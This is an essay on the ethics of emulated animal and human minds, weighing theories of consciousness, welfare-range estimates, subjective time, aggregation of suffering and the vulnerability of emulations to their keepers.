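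Mandelbaum argues against relying on the wiring diagram, though he does not endorse the biological theory. Hormones and antidepressants change how people feel without changing which neurons connect to which, and in the roundworm, chemicals modulate every neuron and every synapse. He accepts that functionalists could reply that the functions that matter are below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. An emulation would then need much more detail and might be impractical to build.

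Mandelbaum has a strong objection to treating a connectome as a mind. It is weaker against a full emulation, which has to behave as the original brain would and so must include any chemistry that affects behaviour. Simulating that chemistry answers the objection if the chemistry matters only for its effects, but no program will be enough if the physical chemicals themselves are needed.

Biological naturalists take the second view. The philosopher John Searle compared consciousness to digestion, noting that a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. The dispute is largely about whether pain is more like digestion or addition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's version of naturalism ties feeling to the way a living body keeps itself alive. A simulated mouse can run low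 on simulated blood sugar, but on this view nothing in the computer is alive and at risk of dying, so the shortage may not feel like anything.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, has the most definite implications for simulated minds. It measures consciousness by how much a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, so what matters is the hardware. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at each step, and the machine breaks up into many small pieces with almost no integration. This is true whether it is running a spreadsheet or a perfect emulation of a human brain, so under the theory neither would be conscious. The same emulation might be conscious on a chip whose physical circuits were wired like a brain. A committee that took the theory seriously would also have to ask about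 the chip in its audit.

Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because a system's score can be very high or very low regardless of what the system can do. They think a good theory should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it. The objection is serious but does not refute the theory, since its supporters deny that consciousness depends on what a system can do.

Seth and Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, both signed the New York Declaration. They take the possibility of conscious insects seriously but doubt that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious. So a committee cannot assume that experts who worry about real flies will also worry about simulated ones.

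### The principle of assuming the most

A laboratory could be running an emulated mouse long before anyone settles these disputes. Under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, researchers should meanwhile treat it as though it could have the original's mental properties. If they would give a real mouse a painkiller, they should therefore give the emulated mouse a virtual one, as Sandberg himself suggests according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

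If the emulated mouse feels nothing, the harm done by following the principle depends on the precaution. Giving the mouse a virtual painkiller may take little effort, provided the model includes the chemistry it acts on. Calling off a study of chronic pain could deprive patients of a treatment. Researchers might also go back to living mice, which almost certainly feel pain, if emulated ones came with the same restrictions. With human emulations, the burden could build up for years. Sandberg pictures a growing number of failed emulations that have no realistic chance of a cure but keep using resources, because they have the same protection as human patients and may not be switched off.

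Ignoring a simulated mouse that does feel pain could be far worse. A researcher with a real mouse can hurt only that mouse, but a program can repeat the same injury thousands of times overnight. Bostrom and Shulman think that, other things being equal, two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one.

The principle takes the original animal as the upper limit on suffering, but a faulty emulation might suffer more than any healthy mouse, for instance if it lacked the circuits that normally dampen pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had a similar worry in 2003. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists have engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He says the machines would experience those deficits and nobody on an ethics committee would represent them.

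Partial models are a bigger problem for the principle. In a talk in New York, Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental processes "as what you're trying to emulate". Taken literally, this would apply to the crudest attempt at emulating a mouse as much as to a perfect emulation. Fudan University's network of 86 billion neurons, whose connections were largely guesswork, would also count as a possible human mind. The written version, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, covers "any emulated system", so a strict reader could say that it excludes partial models, which are nearly all that exist today.

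In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) deals with uncertainty by asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this but needs urgent study. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch counts insects as candidates and roundworms as priorities.

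Birch takes the risk from emulation seriously. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, the issue became real for him when he learned that someone had loaded a version of the OpenWorm model into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm.

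For a complete emulation of a mouse, the two approaches should lead to much the same treatment. They differ for partial models, because Birch asks about the evidence that the system itself can feel. A committee could reasonably call a simulated patch of visual cortex neither a candidate nor a priority, but call a model of the whole mouse cortex a priority because nobody is sure whether a cortex can feel anything without a brainstem. Sandberg's rule has no such middle category. But Birch's approach requires people to judge what counts as a realistic possibility, and a panel of biological naturalists might find none in any program. Sandberg's rule is less vulnerable to this problem because researchers can apply it before philosophers agree. It makes most sense as the default for models that pass an audit as complete emulations, with Birch's categories used for incomplete ones.

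### Reports and repeatable experiments

A human-like mind can say that it is in pain. Among living people this is usually the best evidence there is. For an emulation it is much weaker, because the builders copied the machinery that makes people say such things. If the copy is accurate, it will complain of toothache whether or not it feels one. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{feels}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{does not feel}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{feels})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{does not feel})}\times\frac{P(\text{feels})}{P(\text{does not feel})}.$$

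If an accurate emulation would say it has feelings whether or not it does, its report is equally likely in both cases and doesn't change the odds that it can feel.

Functionalists can reply to the sceptic that if feelings play no part in producing an emulation's complaints, perhaps they play no part in producing a living person's complaints either, and then nobody's word is evidence of pain. The sceptic can fairly respond that other people have the same kind of brain as the listener and the emulation does not. But then the disagreement is about biology again, and talking to the emulation will not resolve it.

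Reports are still useful in other ways. If an emulation said its toothache had disappeared, or that colours had lost all their vividness, that would be strong evidence that the copying had left something out. And if a committee has decided to treat the emulation as sentient, its reports are the easiest way to find out what hurts it and how badly.

The only evidence of whether an animal-like mind can feel is its behaviour and internal activity, but in some ways these are easier to study in a simulation than in a living animal. In the antenna experiment, bumblebees varied so much that the standard deviation of grooming time after the hot probe was larger than the average, which is why the researchers needed dozens of bees and a control group. With an emulated bee, they could save a snapshot, touch the antenna with a hot probe, restore the snapshot and touch the antenna with a cold one. As long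 as the program handled its random numbers the same way both times, any difference would be due to the heat. They could watch every neuron during the test, then repeat it with a virtual painkiller or with one pathway cut.

Experiments like these could show that the emulated bee processes harm as a living bee does, and could reveal which circuits are responsible. They could not show that the emulation feels anything, because functionalists and their critics would predict the same results. If the bee does feel pain, each repeat may hurt it. Researchers should therefore start with harmless trade-offs, such as a choice between weaker and stronger sugar, and use painful tests sparingly.

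Researchers could rerun a human-like emulation just as exactly. It could tell them whether it agreed to take part, and if it refused, they would have a reason to stop.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the method. The probability that a simulated mind can feel is the product of three probabilities: that the original animal is sentient, that software can preserve sentience, and that the particular model includes whatever sentience requires. Suppose the probability that software can preserve sentience is 50%. The table compares complete emulations with the kinds of partial models that exist today.

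| Model | Original is sentient | Software can preserve it | Model includes what matters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, complete emulation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Mouse, complete emulation | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Human, complete emulation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fly, wiring with identical cells | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Mouse, cortex only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0475 |
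| Human-sized network, guessed wiring | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The estimated probability of feeling anything at all is almost the same for a complete emulation of a mouse as for one of a human, because nearly all the doubt is about whether software can feel, which applies equally to both. Among the partial models, the human-sized network has the lowest probability, one-fifteenth of the figure for the fly. These probabilities don't measure how much the feeling would matter.

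There is a trap in the second column of numbers. Each factor should assume that the earlier ones hold, so the entry for the fly ought to be the chance that software can preserve sentience if flies are sentient. That may be well below 0.50. Imagine that only two theories are in the running and that they are equally likely. On a biological theory, flies have a 0.55 chance of being sentient and software can never be. On a theory that requires thoughts about one's own feelings, flies have only a 0.05 chance, but software can preserve sentience. The averages are 0.30 and 0.50, exactly as in the table. Yet a fly emulation can feel something only if the second theory is true, so the correct product is

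$$0.5\times0.05\times1\times0.80=0.02,$$

a sixth of the 0.12 in the table. If the chance for a living mouse is 1 on the biological theory and 0.9 on the other, the mouse's figure drops only from 0.38 to 0.36. The human's stays at 0.40, because both theories agree that living humans are sentient. A committee that wants a figure for a fly should therefore work it out separately under each theory and only then take the average.

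## Deciding how much a simulated mind counts

In the worked example, the chance of feeling anything was 0.38 for a complete emulation of a mouse and 0.40 for one of a human. Few people would conclude that the two count almost equally, but the claim that the mouse counts for less could mean any of three things.

People who say that a mouse counts for less than a human could mean that the mouse is less likely to be sentient, a judgment that new evidence could change even if the mouse stayed the same. They could mean that the mouse can feel less, so that its worst agony is milder than a human's. Or they could mean that the mouse has a lower moral status, so that its pain matters less even when it is exactly as bad as a human's.

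A committee that discounts a mouse's pain needs to know whether it does so because it thinks mice feel less or because it thinks they have a lower status. Once it has estimated how intense the pain is, it should apply a further discount if it thinks mice have a lower status, but it has no reason to if it only thinks they feel less.

### Equal and unequal status

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that a being's moral status makes no difference to how much its pain matters. His principle of equal consideration gives the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. As *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) explains, he considers enjoyment and the avoidance of suffering the most important interests. He compares discounting a pain because of the sufferer's species to discounting it because of their race, since neither species nor race affects how much it hurts.

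Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) point out that someone could save a human rather than a bird without ranking humans above birds, because the human has more to lose by dying. So a follower of Singer can think that deleting an emulated human is much worse than deleting an emulated mouse, while giving the same pain equal weight in both.

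The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that the weight of an interest depends on the status of whoever has it, and that status depends on psychological abilities and potentials (summarised in Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). If a mouse had a tenth of a person's status, ten mouse pains would matter as much as one equally bad human pain.

One of Kagan's main arguments is about fairness. Most people think that those whose lives go worst have a special claim to help. Even a lucky mouse has a shorter life with less in it than a poor person does, so if everyone's welfare counted equally, mice would have some of the strongest claims. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that a mouse's claim is weaker than a person's. A defender of equality could reply that the principle of helping the worst off is at fault, since people devised it with only people in mind.

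Other philosophers combine degrees with a threshold above which everyone has full moral status. David DeGrazia has described a view in which status rises with mental capacity and levels off once a being is a person. Jeff McMahan has considered giving infants and the cleverest animals an intermediate status.

A threshold can explain why people have equal rights even though some are much cleverer than others. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses John Rawls's version, in which citizens are equal because each has two moral powers to at least a minimum degree. These powers are a sense of justice and a capacity to form a view of what makes life good, and having more than the minimum of either gives no one extra status.

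Philosophers disagree about what the threshold is. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists the ability to will, self-awareness and the capacity to care, among others, and an emulated dog might have one of these and lack another. *Artificial Persons* raises the possibility that sentience itself comes in degrees. An emulated woman who reasoned as well as anyone but felt slightly less than people ordinarily do would then have slightly weaker rights if rights declined with the degree of sentience, but full rights if they required only a minimum of it.

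Thresholds are also more awkward for simulated minds than for living animals. Large gaps separate living animals from humans, so few cases fall near the line. But an engineer could build a series of minds between a mouse and a human, each slightly more capable than the last. At some point in the series, one small adjustment would mean that people may no longer use the mind in experiments.

### The same comparison in software

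Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they run on. They argue that rejecting this principle would be like racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour.

The principle doesn't settle whether software can feel. Someone who thinks pain requires living neurons can accept the principle and still deny that an emulated mouse has moral status, because on that view the emulation doesn't have the same experience as the living mouse.

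If an emulation does share the original's experience, the principle carries the comparison between animals and humans into software without changing it. Let $S$ be a being's moral status. Then $S(\text{emulated mouse})=S(\text{mouse})$ and $S(\text{emulated human})=S(\text{human})$, so

$$\frac{S(\text{emulated mouse})}{S(\text{emulated human})}=\frac{S(\text{mouse})}{S(\text{human})}.$$

For Singer, a mouse's pain counts as much as an equal human pain, whether both minds are biological or both are emulated. If Kagan would give a living mouse a tenth of a person's status, he should give an emulated mouse a tenth of an emulated person's. On a threshold view, the emulated human has full moral status and the emulated mouse does not. Moving minds to software therefore does not settle whether mice matter as much as people, nor does it justify treating an emulated person the way a laboratory treats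 mice.

Kagan counts potential toward moral status, which creates a complication for emulated minds. An engineer might be able to upgrade an emulated mouse until it could talk, which a living mouse will never learn to do. If that kind of potential raises status, an emulated mouse could have higher status than the mouse it came from. It seems odd for a mouse's pain to matter more today because of an upgrade nobody has installed, which is a reason to give such potential little weight.

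Bostrom and Yudkowsky also hold that being artificial does not in itself lower a mind's status, just as a human clone would have the same status as any other baby. They accept that origins can create special duties, such as those parents have to their own children but not to other people's. The makers of an emulated mouse might likewise owe it care that other people do not.

### Minds without a species

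Many people would say humans count for more just because they are human. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view, arguing that "it's a human being" gives a reason for favouring someone in a way that "he's white" does not. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that this may seem like a good reason only because those considering it are human.

Most philosophers who appeal to species say that a being has full moral status if ordinary adults of its species have the required mental capacities. Under this species-norm account, babies and people with severe brain injuries have full moral status even if they lack those capacities themselves. Critics ask why the abilities of others should determine how we may treat an individual. McMahan imagines a "superchimp", a chimpanzee genetically edited to be as intelligent as a ten-year-old child. If only members of a cognitively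 sophisticated species can have full moral status, the superchimp cannot have it, however well it reasons.

Simulated minds make the account harder to apply, since biologists group animals into species by features such as ancestry and interbreeding, and programs don't breed. If a simulation inherits the species of its source brain, then Fudan University's network, which is based on a human brain scan but has guessed wiring, would count as human, and a rule that gave it full moral status would be implausible. The rule could require a complete emulation, but a complete emulation of a healthy adult would have the required capacities anyway, so its species would make no difference.

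Another answer is to treat each type of program as its own kind and ask what is normal for it. But whoever runs the programs controls what is normal. If a company ran a million damaged copies of a human emulation and ten healthy ones, damage would be the norm, and the damaged copies would lose their protection.

The table sets out how the main views treat three hard cases.

| Case | Equal consideration | Degrees of status | Threshold for persons | Species norm |
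|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated human infant | Pain counts in full | Below an adult's, unless potential raises it | Not full, unless potential is enough | Full, if it counts as human |
| Damaged human emulation with a dog's capacities | Same as an emulated dog | Same as an emulated dog, unless it could recover | Not full | Full, if it counts as human |
| Mouse emulation enhanced until it talks and plans | Like interests count as a human's do | At or near a human's | Full | A mouse's, if it keeps its source species |

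An emulated infant has an animal-like mind for now. People who base moral status on potential would protect it because it could grow into an adult, but it will grow up only if its keepers give it enough time and a brain that can develop. They could instead keep it at six months old for ever. It would be perverse if their decision to stop its growth also removed its claim against that decision, so anyone who relies on potential should count what the infant could become under reasonable care.

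Basing moral status on potential also makes it hard to limit what has that status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* notes that an unfertilised egg and a sperm together have the potential to become an adult, though opponents of abortion rarely want to give the pair full moral status. Similarly, a stored brain scan and an idle computer together have the potential to become a person, but few people would say that a laboratory wrongs anyone by leaving the computer switched off.

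The damaged human emulation is probably the most troubling case, because equal consideration gives it no priority over an emulated dog, and might put the dog first if the dog could suffer more. There can still be good reasons to look after the damaged emulation, even if it has no such priority. Its makers caused the damage, they may have made promises to the person whose brain they scanned, and that person's family may still care about the emulation. If the original scan survives, the makers may be able to repair the emulation. A committee can weigh these reasons without claiming that the emulation's pain is worse than an equally intense pain in the dog.

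The species norm gives the least plausible result for the enhanced mouse. If this mouse can plan its future and ask researchers to stop, denying it a person's protection because its brain began as a mouse's looks like the prejudice that the account was meant to avoid. The threshold view handles this case better and still allows the ordinary emulated mouse to be treated differently.

### Estimates of welfare ranges

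*Welfare Range Estimates*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in January 2023, is the largest attempt to estimate how much animals can feel. It compares eleven farmed species with humans. It assumes, as Singer does, that equal amounts of welfare count equally. It also assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as anxiety-like behaviour. Duffy explains the calculation in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait. "Likely yes" became a probability between 75% and 100%, and a trait with no evidence either way counted as absent. A program then drew traits at random 10,000 times according to these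 probabilities and added them up, giving the traits that the team was confident about five times as much weight as the rest. It compared the result with the score of a human, whom the team assumed to have every trait. The team used eight formulas for turning traits into scores, and a ninth model based only on the number of neurons.

Before combining the eight formulas, the team multiplied each result by the probability that the species is sentient, so the published figures already account for the chance that it isn't. Dividing them by the median probability gives only a rough idea of the range an animal would have if it were sentient, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the ratio.

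| Animal | Published median | 5th to 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience | Rough range if sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.973 | 0.53 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.904 | 0.37 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 | 0.328 | 0.27 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0–0.461 | 0.422 | 0.17 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0–0.073 | 0.039 | 0.05 |

The pig's published figure is almost six times the carp's, but most of that gap comes from doubt about whether carp feel anything. Part of that doubt comes from the starting probabilities. Duffy reports that the team used those for crabs because earlier work had produced none for carp or salmon.

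A committee using a welfare range also has to judge how badly off the animal is within it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a chicken whose range is 10% of a human's. The chicken is 50% as badly off as it could be in a cage, and 25% as badly off as it could be outside one. Leaving the cage therefore improves its welfare by 25% of the bad half of its range. Since $0.10\times0.25=0.025$, a year out of the cage is worth 2.5% of a healthy year of human life.

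The list includes no mouse or dog. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, Rethink Priorities gives a 70% probability that no vertebrate on the list has more than twice the welfare range of any other. A committee could therefore use a figure between the carp's and the pig's, such as 0.4, for an emulated mouse, as long as it treats the figure as a guess. It shouldn't use a living animal's figure for a partial model such as Eon's fly, which cannot learn or get hungry and so lacks many of the traits that went into the scores.

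Editing could also give a mind feelings more intense than its source species can have. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a fire can destroy all of an animal's chances to reproduce within seconds, while no single meal could improve them as much. Engineers could remove that imbalance, or create bliss or misery beyond anything a human can feel.

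### Disputes about the estimates

*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a 2024 critique by the head of a charity that helps people, identifies four choices that raised the animals' scores. The researchers were mostly sympathetic to animals, assumed hedonism, gave little weight to neuron counts, and scored a trait such as fear the same in a pig as in a human. According to the critique, different choices could have lowered the medians by a factor of 5 to 500, though some of the multipliers behind that range are guesses.

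Bob Fischer, who led the project, replied that the critique had shown which way the choices leaned but not that any of them was wrong. He added that giving 20% of the weight to the possibility that animals have no welfare range would not cut the estimates by anything like a factor of ten. He is right, since it would cut an average by only a fifth. But this is also a weakness of averaging, because a model on which animals feel almost nothing can barely lower the result, however good the evidence for it, unless the researchers give it nearly all the weight.

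The choice of unit matters too. Suppose there is an even chance that a mouse's range is equal to a human's or a hundredth of it. Measured in human units, the average is

$$\frac{1+0.01}{2}=0.505,$$

so a mouse counts for about half a human. But in mouse units, a human is worth either 1 mouse or 100, which averages 50.5, so a mouse counts for about a fiftieth of a human. The same beliefs have produced answers that differ by a factor of 25. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* considers whether this problem affects Rethink Priorities' figures, which use human units. One defence of human units is that people know from experience what human pain is like and have to estimate the mouse's from there.

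Hedonism may matter less than it seems to. Rethink Priorities argues in *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare on most theories, so dropping hedonism would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, though that is still a large change for a committee deciding about mice. Tatjana Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* that the view that all species have an equal capacity for welfare is at least as plausible as the view that their capacities differ, but she concedes that her arguments are not decisive.

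In June 2026, *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities’s Moral Weights Project* objected that a yes-or-no score treats shrimp and bonobos alike as "social", although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. A reply from the project agreed with all of the essay's criticisms and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. It said the main argument for small differences is that if only pleasure and pain matter, there is little reason to expect humans and animals to differ very much, and anyone who claims a large difference should have to justify it.

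That argument supports Fischer's cautious conclusion in *New Open Access Book* that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than a human's, but it doesn't justify an estimate precise to two or three decimal places. If a committee would reach a different answer with an estimate of 0.05 than with 0.5, it should admit that the estimates can't settle its question.

### Subjective time

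A fast computer can give an emulation many hours of experience in one hour of clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a living brain. It would experience about 17 minutes for every second of clock time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" proposes that when the length of an experience matters morally, we should count its subjective length. The paper doesn't argue for this, but there is a simple argument for it. If a mouse's brain, body and world are all sped up equally, the mouse goes through exactly the same steps as it would at natural speed and can't detect any difference. An hour of pain, as the mouse experiences it, would seem to be as bad whether the computer takes an hour or four seconds to run it. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on the physical activity of the hardware could disagree, because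 that activity is shorter when the simulation runs faster.

A painful test that runs for eight hours at a hundred times natural speed would give a simulated mouse more than a month of pain. Slow models have the opposite effect. If the Fudan network had been in pain throughout its ten-hour run, the pain would have counted as lasting only five minutes.

Subjective speed matters for humans in ways it may not for mice. If a simulated person ran a thousand times faster than a biological one, four calendar years in prison would feel like 4,000 years to her, and she would know how much of the sentence was left. A simulated mouse probably can't dread the remaining hours of an experiment, but it would still experience them.

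### Combining the numbers

For someone who accepts equal consideration, the expected weight of a group's suffering is

$$W=p\times r\times q\times n\times t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that they can feel, $r$ is their welfare range if they can, $q$ is how bad the pain is as a share of the worst they can feel, $n$ is their number and $t$ is how long each suffers in subjective hours. Kagan would multiply the result by their status.

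Suppose a laboratory has a computer just powerful enough to run one human emulation at natural speed. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so if the computing power needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, the same computer could run 1,200 mouse emulations at natural speed, or 120 at ten times natural speed. The table uses the second option and compares the emulations over one hour of clock time. Its probabilities come from the earlier worked example and, like its other numbers, are only illustrative.

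| Factor | Emulated mice | Emulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of feeling ($p$) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Welfare range if sentient ($r$) | 0.40 | 1 |
| Severity of the pain ($q$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number ($n$) | 120 | 1 |
| Subjective hours each ($t$) | 10 | 1 |
| Expected weight ($W$) | 91.2 | 0.2 |

The mice's pain outweighs the human's by 456 to 1, almost entirely because of their number and speed. With both running at natural speed, three mice would be enough to outweigh one human. (The calculation counts every mouse separately, which is more doubtful if they are exact copies.)

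The 38% is the chance that all 120 mice can feel, not an estimate that about 46 of them can. If software can't feel, none of them do. So there is a 62% chance that nothing bad happens to any mouse, and a 38% chance of suffering equivalent to 240 hours of the worst human pain.

The doubt about software also has no effect on the comparison in the table, because it applies equally to the human emulation. If the committee cut the probability that software can preserve sentience from 50% to 1%, both weights would fall to a fiftieth of their value and the ratio would still be 456 to 1. A living patient in the same pain for an hour has a weight of 0.5, which doesn't depend on that probability. The same cut would therefore lower the ratio of the mice's weight to the patient's from about 182 to less than 4.

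Anyone making such a calculation can easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose a committee assessing a complete emulation of a bee starts with the published figure for bees, 0.071. It multiplies this by the chance that software can preserve sentience (0.5) and the chance that the model includes what matters (0.8), which gives 0.028. It should not also multiply by the 0.422 probability that bees are sentient, which would give 0.012, because the published figure already accounts for that probability.

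The same mistake would lower a pig's score by only 3%, since pigs are almost certainly sentient, but it would make a silkworm's score about 26 times too small. The error is therefore largest for the simplest minds. The safest way to avoid it is to start with an estimate of the range that assumes sentience, then multiply by each probability once. This also lets the committee do the calculation separately under each theory of consciousness, as it should when the probabilities depend on one another.

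Other factors can overlap in the same way. A committee might lower the mouse's welfare range because the mouse has no sense of its own life, then lower its status for the same reason. Kagan could defend doing both, but he would have to show that the second discount reflects something the first missed. The published ranges already include a small adjustment for how fast each species may experience time, so adding another because a bee's senses work faster than a human's would count that difference twice. Multiplying by the speed of the computer is still correct.

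### When many mice outweigh one person

Cases like this may arise well before anyone emulates a human. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, quotes a participant who expected "a lot of" early digital minds with some experience but a smaller welfare range than a human's. A small discount for status would not stop them from outweighing a person. If each mouse had a tenth of a human's status, the mice in the table would still outweigh the person by about 46 to 1. The person would outweigh them only if each mouse's status were below 1/456 of a human's, and a laboratory with a bigger computer could offset even that by simulating more mice.

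Defenders of rights object to adding up pains at all. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks it should free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to the technician's suffering. By the same reasoning, the mild discomfort of any number of mice could not outweigh one person's agony.

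But the mice in the example are in severe pain, and if their worst pains are 40% as intense as a human's, it is hard to call those pains trivial compared with the emulated woman's. Even Tom Regan's theory of animal rights may not protect her. Regan held that it would be right to throw a million dogs out of a lifeboat to save a few humans, because death harms a human far more than it harms a dog. But he also held that the number of victims matters when the harms are comparable. If the mice's pain is comparable to hers, his theory seems to favour the mice.

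Rights protect an emulated woman more when someone proposes to use her. On a threshold view, a laboratory may not torture her to spare a thousand emulated mice, even if this would reduce total suffering, because she has not agreed to it and is not the laboratory's to use. Regan would give the mice a similar right if they have beliefs, memories and some sense of the future. On either view, the laboratory can calculate total suffering to estimate how much is at stake, but not to justify the torture.

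Shulman and Bostrom reply that, even for people who believe in rights, a group of digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to scarce resources without anyone violating a human's rights. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, they see a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds in a shortage. Suppose the laboratory has one technician and two faults, one causing pain to the emulated woman and the other to the 120 mice. The technician wouldn't be using anyone by repairing either fault first, so the woman's right not to be used doesn't give her priority. A committee that wants to help her first will need a different reason, such as a promise the laboratory made to her.

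## Comparing vulnerability and deciding whether to create the mind

The expected weight of a mind's suffering measures how bad it would be to hurt that mind, but not how likely anyone is to do it. The likelihood depends on how much power the mind's keepers have and what stops them from misusing it. A simulated mind can't run without somebody else's computer, so its keepers have about as much power over it as anyone can have over another being. A committee should consider this before the mind exists, while it can still decide not to create a being that vulnerable.

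### Degrees of vulnerability

Chomanski borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if three conditions hold:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

A diabetic stranded on an island where one person owns all the insulin is vulnerable to that person. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats each of its conditions as a matter of degree. The diabetic is less vulnerable if several islanders have insulin, if what they control is merely useful to him, or if they are allowed to refuse him only for certain reasons.

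Extra suppliers help only if they are independent. Suppose each islander has a 10% chance of refusing. If three of them decide separately, the chance that they all refuse is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, but if two always copy the third, the chance is still one in ten. Rivals are even better, because one may be more willing to help when the other has refused.

The definition is about withholding something an emulation needs, but many of the dangers come from what people do to it. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, points out that anyone with access to the computer can erase an emulation or change its mental states, and that somebody could copy it without anyone noticing. The definition can cover these dangers if we count being left intact as one of the things an emulation needs. But then giving more people access no longer makes the emulation safer, because each new person could torture it as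 well as keep it running if the others refused.

An emulation is no less vulnerable when a second laboratory has its own copy. The first emulation still can't leave unless its keeper releases it, and the copy is another mind that depends on the second laboratory.

### An emulated dog and an emulated adult

The table applies these measures to an emulated dog and an emulated woman, assuming that both can feel and that no special law protects either.

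| | Emulated dog | Emulated woman |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from its keeper | Computing power, an intact program, a body and surroundings, company | The same, plus honest information, privacy and a say in her future |
| How important the need is | Its survival depends on it | Her survival depends on it |
| Who else could meet it | Another laboratory, if the keeper hands the dog over | Another laboratory, which she could approach herself if she could contact it |
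| How free the keeper is to refuse | Almost completely | Almost completely, unless she can bargain or find allies |
| Secret erasure, editing or copying | Possible | Possible |
| Deception, threats, exploitation of skills, dread | Limited | Severe |
| Complaining, consenting, making contracts, leaving | Not without a human to act for it | Possible if others let her |

Both are close to the extreme on all three of Chomanski's measures. A living dog is much less vulnerable, because although it depends on its owner for food, it can run away, scavenge or bark until a neighbour comes if the owner stops feeding it. The emulated dog cannot leave its simulated world, and people can hear it bark only if its keeper leaves the sound on.

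Affection protects many dependent beings when rules don't. Chomanski notes that parents usually have a special bond with their children, and doubts that people will have one with the emulations they create. People may also feel affection for the wrong minds. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes Schwitzgebel's visit to Disneyland, where he watched ASIMO, a small humanoid robot with big dark eyes, dance and kick footballs. Afterward he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he assumed it felt nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that people will care too little about a mind in a simulated world if they have no good way to interact with it. An emulated dog with a well-drawn face might therefore be safer than an emulated woman who appears only as lines of text, and both might be safer than an emulated mouse that isn't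 displayed at all.

### Harms that depend on understanding

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that around 2080 a company named OpenMind builds a simulated woman called Emma. OpenMind wants to sell her labour and to be sure that she will never turn against people. Its engineers repeatedly trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, then watch what she does. If they dislike her choices, they erase her memory of the test, adjust her brain and try again. They also find that she does office work most productively when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state.

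Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. An emulated dog could also suffer about half of these wrongs. Its keepers could create it for bad reasons, and they could hurt, confine, stunt or destroy it. They could fool it by pretending to throw a ball, but they couldn't give it false beliefs about its whole life, since it has no beliefs of that kind. It wouldn't mind being watched, and it has no political views to suppress.

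Threats and dread also depend on understanding. A keeper can frighten the emulated woman just by telling her that he will delete her unless she works faster. The dog can learn to fear something unpleasant only after experiencing it.

A woman who can understand a threat can also report it, negotiate or ask for help. The dog can be harmed in fewer ways but has almost no way to defend itself. Chomanski points out that animal-like minds would find it hard or impossible to communicate their choices and would probably have no legal power to make agreements, so they could not hire protectors or move to a better keeper.

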